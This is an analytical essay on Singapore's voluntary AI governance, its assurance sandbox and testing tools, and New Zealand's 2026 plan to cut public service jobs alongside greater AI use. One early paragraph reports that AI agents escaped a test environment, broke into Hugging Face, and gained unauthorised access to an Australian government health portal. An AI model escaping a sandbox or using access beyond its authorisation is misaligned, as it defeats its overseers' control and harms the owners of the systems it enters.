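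Manoj Harjani, whose article the professor was replying to, worries more about safety. He argues in Issues in Science and Technology that debate on AI governance dwells on unintended harm, such as bias, and neglects people who deliberately misuse or trick a system, for instance by fooling the face recognition that controls a door. Guidance for well-meaning companies does not restrain attackers, but it can make the companies' systems harder to attack, and the sandbox does test for malicious prompts. Harjani thinks some existing cybersecurity rules could extend to AI.

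He also observed in 2025 that Singapore had stayed out of the debate on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and preferred problems it could deal with now. That became harder in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. These failures occurred at a foreign developer, so a binding Singaporean law on companies that use AI would have done no more to prevent them than the voluntary frameworks did.

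The same is largely true of pressure from the great powers, Harjani's other main concern. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements for sales of advanced chips to Singapore. Singapore can choose how strictly to regulate AI at home, but Washington can still decide how much computing power it can buy.

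A different criticism concerns sandboxes. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, reviews ten years of sandboxes in financial technology, where regulators typically let selected firms try products under fewer rules. She finds evidence that the firms benefit. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, for example, found that British participants raised more capital. But she finds little evidence on whether the public gains. Regulators learn only about firms that volunteer, and they may come to see the industry as those firms do. An agency that has nurtured a company may also want it to succeed and become its "cheerleader". She fears that AI sandboxes will put innovation ahead of protection in the same way.

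Supporters reply that legislation is slow and can be out of date by the time it takes effect. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, notes that the European Union first drafted its AI Act before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, and argues that a controlled trial can find dangers before the public is exposed to them. Singapore's AI sandbox is also easier to defend because it tests products without suspending any law. This makes it similar to Allen's suggested alternative, in which regulators advise firms and learn from them while the rules stay in force.

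Her worry about priorities still applies. The sandbox's stated aims are to lower barriers to adoption, inform testing standards and help a market for assurance grow. Meeting these aims may make products safer, but protecting the public is not one of them. Testers also join partly to find customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient with the companies they examine. Publishing every result in full, including failures, would partly address both concerns.

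### Towards an aviation model?

On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, wrote that AI would need "similar set-ups" to civil aviation "in time to come". *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that she pointed to the thousands of standards and regulations that govern how companies build and service aircraft and how airports run. Five days earlier Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on developers to slow the advance of their models' capabilities.

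Aviation safety relies heavily on legal requirements. An airline may not fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, however confident it is in its own tests. Teo cited Singapore's AI Verify, model frameworks and AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models for safety risks, but none of them requires a company to pass a test before releasing a product. Nine days before her post, MDDI (2026) described new transparency guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline" and did not promise to make them mandatory. The government has been more willing to compel social media companies, which will have to verify users' ages more robustly, according to CNA's *NDR 2026* (2026).

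Singapore has gone further on AI governance abroad than at home. It joined more than 20 countries in a call for control of frontier AI. On 24 September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, said that countries need not regulate alike but should agree on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards apply and how to report incidents (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Three days later, CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called for common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution. This is consistent with Singapore's caution at home, because if companies leave over differences between countries' rules, common rules remove much of their reason to leave.

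The government's tone at home has also hardened. In early October, Teo called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to openly available models. Within days, CNA published *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). However, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How told Parliament on 7 October that existing guidelines and regulations already applied to AI agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. None of these statements commits Singapore to a general AI law, so the voluntary approach is under review but still in place.

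In a debate on 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a registry in which anyone dealing with an AI agent could check its identity and what it was authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would work with industry and assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed. She added that the financial regulator was developing a system to verify agents before they carry out transactions. AsiaOne reports that GovTech, the government's technology agency, is already building an internal registry of the agents that government agencies deploy and the officers responsible for each.

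## Can other countries copy Singapore? The debate of 2026

In May 2026 New Zealand's government announced that it would cut about 8,700 public service jobs over three years and make more use of AI. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, pointed to Singapore, which he had recently visited, as having been better at applying AI and other technology in government, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026). New Zealand, which has slightly fewer people than Singapore, seemed to be copying another small state.

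The Spinoff's *The right's weird new obsession* dates the New Zealand right's admiration for Singapore to at least 2016, when Roger Douglas, the founder of the ACT party, co-wrote a paper praising Singapore's health and welfare services. By 2026 the attraction was how Singapore's government works, which NZ Herald's *Can NZ follow Singapore's success path?* summed up as fewer departments, better financial analysis and more AI.

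The NZ Herald also interviewed Maniam about whether New Zealand could ever be the "Singapore of the South Pacific", and what public service cuts had to do with it. In a one-line summary, the Blavatnik School of Government says he spoke about Singapore's economic success but gives none of his arguments, so the summary doesn't show whether he supported or opposed the cuts. In his doctorate, several years before this plan, he advised against using Singapore's methods in New Zealand, but only for acquiring technical skills.

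### Fewer staff, more AI

The finance minister, Nicola Willis, set a target of no more than 55,000 full-time equivalent staff by July 2029. Most agencies would lose 2% of their operating budget in the first year and 5% in each of the next two, leaving about 88% of the original budget before inflation. The cuts would spare teachers, doctors, nurses, police and defence staff. The government expected to save NZ$2.4 billion and spend it on priorities such as health, education and defence.

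Some of this could work without AI. Luxon complained of duplicated IT and accounts payable services, and ten agencies that shared one payments office would probably need fewer clerks. The savings from AI are less certain. In the radio commentary *What you don't hear about Singapore's public service*, MacDonald (2026) quotes Paul Goldsmith, the public service minister, as saying of AI's opportunities that "none of us know what they are yet". MacDonald also objects that Singapore spends heavily on AI, while New Zealand's government was not talking about what it would have to spend.

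Allen, Boston and Macaulay, of Victoria University of Wellington, raise a different concern in *The push for a smaller public service*. They argue that AI trials have shown promise only in narrow settings, and that cutting staff would remove the knowledge agencies need to oversee the new systems. AI vendors might then become "the new public service", the kind of dependence Maniam wants to prevent through in-skilling. The three academics also expected lower consultancy spending to reduce outside expertise, but Poole (2026), in *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service*, gives official figures showing that this spending rose 7.2% in a year, to NZ$655 million in 2025/26.

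Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning. It sent welfare recipients automated demands for money that many of them did not owe. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion, but the scheme has cost A$2.4 billion so far, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions. Robodebt used crude averages of people's income, not a modern AI model, so it is weak evidence of how accurate today's systems are. But it shows how many people one wrong rule can affect when a machine applies it to everybody.

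Too few staff can also cause mistakes. The Public Service Association's *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026) blames job losses at the Ministry of Social Development for the ministry wrongly cutting 14,450 people's benefits. The association is the public servants' union, so it has an interest in that explanation, and the number alone does not show that more staff would have prevented the errors.

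### Counting public servants

MacDonald's main complaint was that people who hold up Singapore as a model leave out how many public servants it has. His figures give these rates:

| | Public servants | Population | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, May 2026 | 65,000 | 5.3 million | 12.3 |
| New Zealand after the planned cut | 55,000 | 5.3 million | 10.4 |
| Singapore | 158,000 | 6.1 million | 25.9 |

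On these numbers, Singapore has 2.1 times as many public servants per resident as New Zealand, and New Zealand's planned cut would raise that to 2.5 times. However, the two totals may not cover the same kinds of workers. New Zealand's covers the core public service, which leaves out most teachers, doctors, nurses and police. MacDonald does not say what the 158,000 covers. If it includes teachers, police or the staff of statutory boards (public agencies with their own founding laws, such as the Infocomm Media Development Authority), much of the gap comes from differing definitions. The gap would disappear if about 83,000 of the 158,000 did jobs that New Zealand's total excludes.

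A fair comparison would need both governments' totals for the same occupations. Without those, MacDonald's numbers can't show that Singapore has the larger state, but they don't support the idea that it manages with fewer people either.

New Zealand's history shows how much the definition matters. Willis said that public servants had historically been about 1% of the population. Allen, Boston and Macaulay find the basis for this unclear. They give figures of 88,000 public servants in 1985 (2.7% of the population) and 35,000 in 1995 (just under 1%). The number fell partly because reforms turned government departments into state-owned companies, whose staff no longer counted as public servants.

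The extra work for the remaining staff is easier to estimate. New Zealand had 63,912 full-time equivalent staff in June 2026, according to official data quoted by Poole. If the workload did not change, 55,000 people would each have to do about 16% more. AI might make that possible in an office that mostly handles documents, but it would help much less in prisons and at the border, where Labour leader Chris Hipkins said some of the cuts would fall. The cuts may also be larger than announced. *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Cabinet papers suggest more than 11,000 jobs may have to go.

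### An election in the middle of the plan

New Zealand voted on 7 November. Labour had said it would halt the restructuring of a newly merged ministry, which planned to cut its roles from 1,675 to 1,275, according to News Wire's *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election* (2026). The Greens had promised to reverse the wider job cuts. The final count left Luxon's three-party coalition with 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026).

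Luxon stayed on as caretaker and opened talks with the Opportunity Party, which he had repeatedly ruled out working with during the campaign, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. If the talks fail, the country will have to vote again. The election therefore left the plan's future undecided.

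Meanwhile officials went on preparing cuts. Four days after the vote, the Public Service Commission proposed reducing the seven-month-old Government Digital Delivery Agency from 158 permanent roles to 113 and from 14 fixed-term roles to one. These figures come from the union, as reported in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026). The agency would also stop delivering digital services and advise other agencies instead. That could work if those agencies have engineers who can act on the advice, but otherwise they will probably hand the work to vendors. The plan is at odds with following Singapore, whose government technology agency builds its own systems.

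### What is easy to copy

Singapore's testing tools are the easiest part of its approach for other countries to copy. Its AI Verify toolkit is open source, and so is Veritas, a toolkit for banks and insurers that Singapore's financial regulator developed with 31 financial institutions. A bank in New Zealand could download either one and start testing. But AI Verify does not set ethical standards itself, as Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) point out in *Governing intelligence*, a study of Singapore's approach published by Cambridge University Press. Someone in New Zealand would still have to decide how large a gap between groups of borrowers was acceptable. A chatbot that answers in Māori would also need test questions in Māori.

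Other countries can copy sandboxes nearly as easily, even if they prefer binding law. The European Union's AI Act requires member countries to set up AI sandboxes, alone or jointly, alongside the duties it imposes on companies. Singapore's assurance sandbox suspends no rules, so another government could open one like it without passing a law. It would still need companies willing to volunteer and specialists able to test their products.

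Splitting a project into modules mostly requires different contracts, though someone in government has to make the parts fit together. Employing technical staff is harder to copy. Any government can decide to hire engineers, but it must pay them competitively and keep them long enough to learn how its systems work. New Zealand's digital agency shows how soon a government can reverse such a decision.

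### The threat behind voluntary rules

Voluntary guidance may work better in Singapore because companies know the government could quickly replace it with law. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde call this capacity an important difference from countries where legislation is slower and more contested. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and no upper house or regional parliament can hold up a bill.

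Suppose following the guidance costs an industry $1 million a year and a law would cost it $5 million. The industry gains by cooperating if that lowers the chance of a law by more than 20 percentage points. Companies in Singapore might well believe it does. Where governments struggle to pass bills, companies may put the chance of a law at 10% whatever they do, in which case cooperating would cost them more than it saves. Even in Singapore, each company would prefer to leave the cooperating to its rivals, but a regulator can prevent this more easily when there are few companies. It can know 31 financial institutions individually, whereas the European Union has several thousand banks and has to deal with many of them through associations.

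Comparing Singapore with New Zealand helps to separate the advantage of a simple government structure from that of long one-party rule. New Zealand also has a single-chamber parliament and no states or provinces, so its structure is nearly as simple. But its governments usually need coalition partners and face voters every three years, and a plan for cuts announced in May was in doubt by the end of November. This uncertainty has a benefit, because voters who thought the cuts reckless had a chance to stop them within six months. Long one-party rule makes policy more predictable, but it can keep a mistaken policy in place for longer.

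### "Singapore" as a British slogan

In Britain, "Singapore" has often meant simply a country with low taxes and few regulations. After the 2016 vote to leave the European Union, "Singapore-on-Thames" became shorthand for a Britain like that, which some people hoped for and others feared.

The slogan leaves out most of what the Singaporean state does. Academia SG, a website run by scholars of Singapore, describes a government that planned land use, owned most of the land, directed compulsory savings and held strategic stakes in companies. It can influence a company as its landlord, investor, customer or regulator. A British government that copied only the light regulation would give up one means of influence without gaining the others.

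Britain could use Singapore's AI tests without deregulating anything. In 2023 it set up a public institute to test advanced models, before Singapore had one, so its larger size was no obstacle. A British government with a large majority can also pass laws fast enough to make voluntary guidance credible, at least until the next election.

New Zealand's comparisons can be just as selective. When Amazon's cloud business launched a NZ$7.5 billion group of data centres there, Luxon cited Singapore and Ireland as inspiration. In *Politicians love comparing NZ's economy to Singapore or Ireland*, Dowell calls such comparisons "simplistic and misleading" and argues that New Zealand is unlikely to be able to follow either country because of politics and geography.

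### Markets that companies cannot leave

The European Union has less reason to copy Singapore's reliance on guidance. Suppose a developer earns $5 a year in profit from each resident of a market, and following a new safety law would cost it $50 million a year. In a country of six million people, the developer earns $30 million, so it would leave. In the European Union, with about 450 million people, it earns $2.25 billion and would stay. If it then sold the safer product everywhere, Singaporeans would benefit from a law that their own government could not have imposed.

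Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde suggest that voluntary rules also help Singapore, a small importer of technology, avoid clashing with the different regimes of the United States, the European Union and China. This reason does not apply to those three, because they set the regimes.

A large market doesn't make a law easier to write, though it does make it easier to enforce. According to the same study, the European Union designed its AI Act around systems with specific purposes and then had trouble fitting in general-purpose models. Singapore had a similar problem, since its first framework was supposed to cover every kind of AI but the country still needed a second one for generative AI. But it published a draft in early 2024 and finished it that May, much faster than most legislatures can amend a statute.

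The United States has a large market too, but the federal government and fifty states share the power to regulate it, so companies may face conflicting rules. But a state can act when Congress does not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California has about 39 million people and is home to several of those developers, so they would find the state hard to avoid. A city-state can decide quickly because it has only one level of government, but it has no other level to act if that one doesn't.

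### Are small governments at an advantage?

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, thinks small governments may have the advantage. In GovInsider's *Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how*, he presents Singapore's guidance on AI agents as a model for countries with few resources. He recommends that governments put a first version into practice within six months, learn from it, and issue a revision in the next six. He says the European Union spent years on its AI Act, while many developing countries do nothing as they wait for a perfect framework.

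He admits that the Singaporean guidance assumes a capacity for continuous monitoring that most governments lack. He proposes building agents that need less monitoring. An agent might read a database but not change it, or draft an email but not send it. Officials would approve important actions and be able to undo mistakes. He also wants governments to use agents before they regulate companies, so that officials know how the technology behaves. His timetable allows three months for workshops, sandboxed trials until the end of the first year, and services for the public by the end of the second.

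Restricting what an agent can do is good advice for a government of any size, but the approvals require staff. If an agency handles 1,000 benefit decisions a day and an official needs five minutes to check each one, it needs about ten full-time officials to do the checking. An agency short of engineers may find these officials easier to recruit than engineers, but it still has to employ them.

Some of the advantages Shareef describes do not come from being small. He compares Singapore's guidance with Europe's law, but guidance is quicker to write than law in any country, and the United States also has a voluntary AI risk framework. He also says that building safeguards into new systems costs less than adding them to old ones, which favours countries that digitise late, whatever their size. A small government may still revise its guidance faster because it has fewer agencies and companies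 to consult.

*Governing intelligence* is more cautious. Its authors, who work at Singapore Management University, think Singapore's approach may appeal to other countries, but they call it an open question whether it would work in economies of a different size with different regulatory cultures. They see Singapore's influence in the voluntary AI guide that ASEAN published in 2024, which is broadly consistent with Singapore's own framework. But they warn that parts of the approach may work poorly, or not at all, in other ASEAN countries, which have different resources and institutions. A government can adopt the same text within months but may not have the staff to check whether companies follow it.

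A country that copies Singapore's documents may also copy their weaknesses. The study cites a comparison of six jurisdictions' rules for generative AI, which checked how fully their documents covered 15 governance tasks. Singapore's documents covered five tasks only partly and left significant gaps in five others, such as protecting users' control over their data and over decisions made by AI models. But they were the only ones to deal fully with assessing and reducing toxic output. The comparison is older than Singapore's guidance on AI agents, and it didn't measure how companies behaved.
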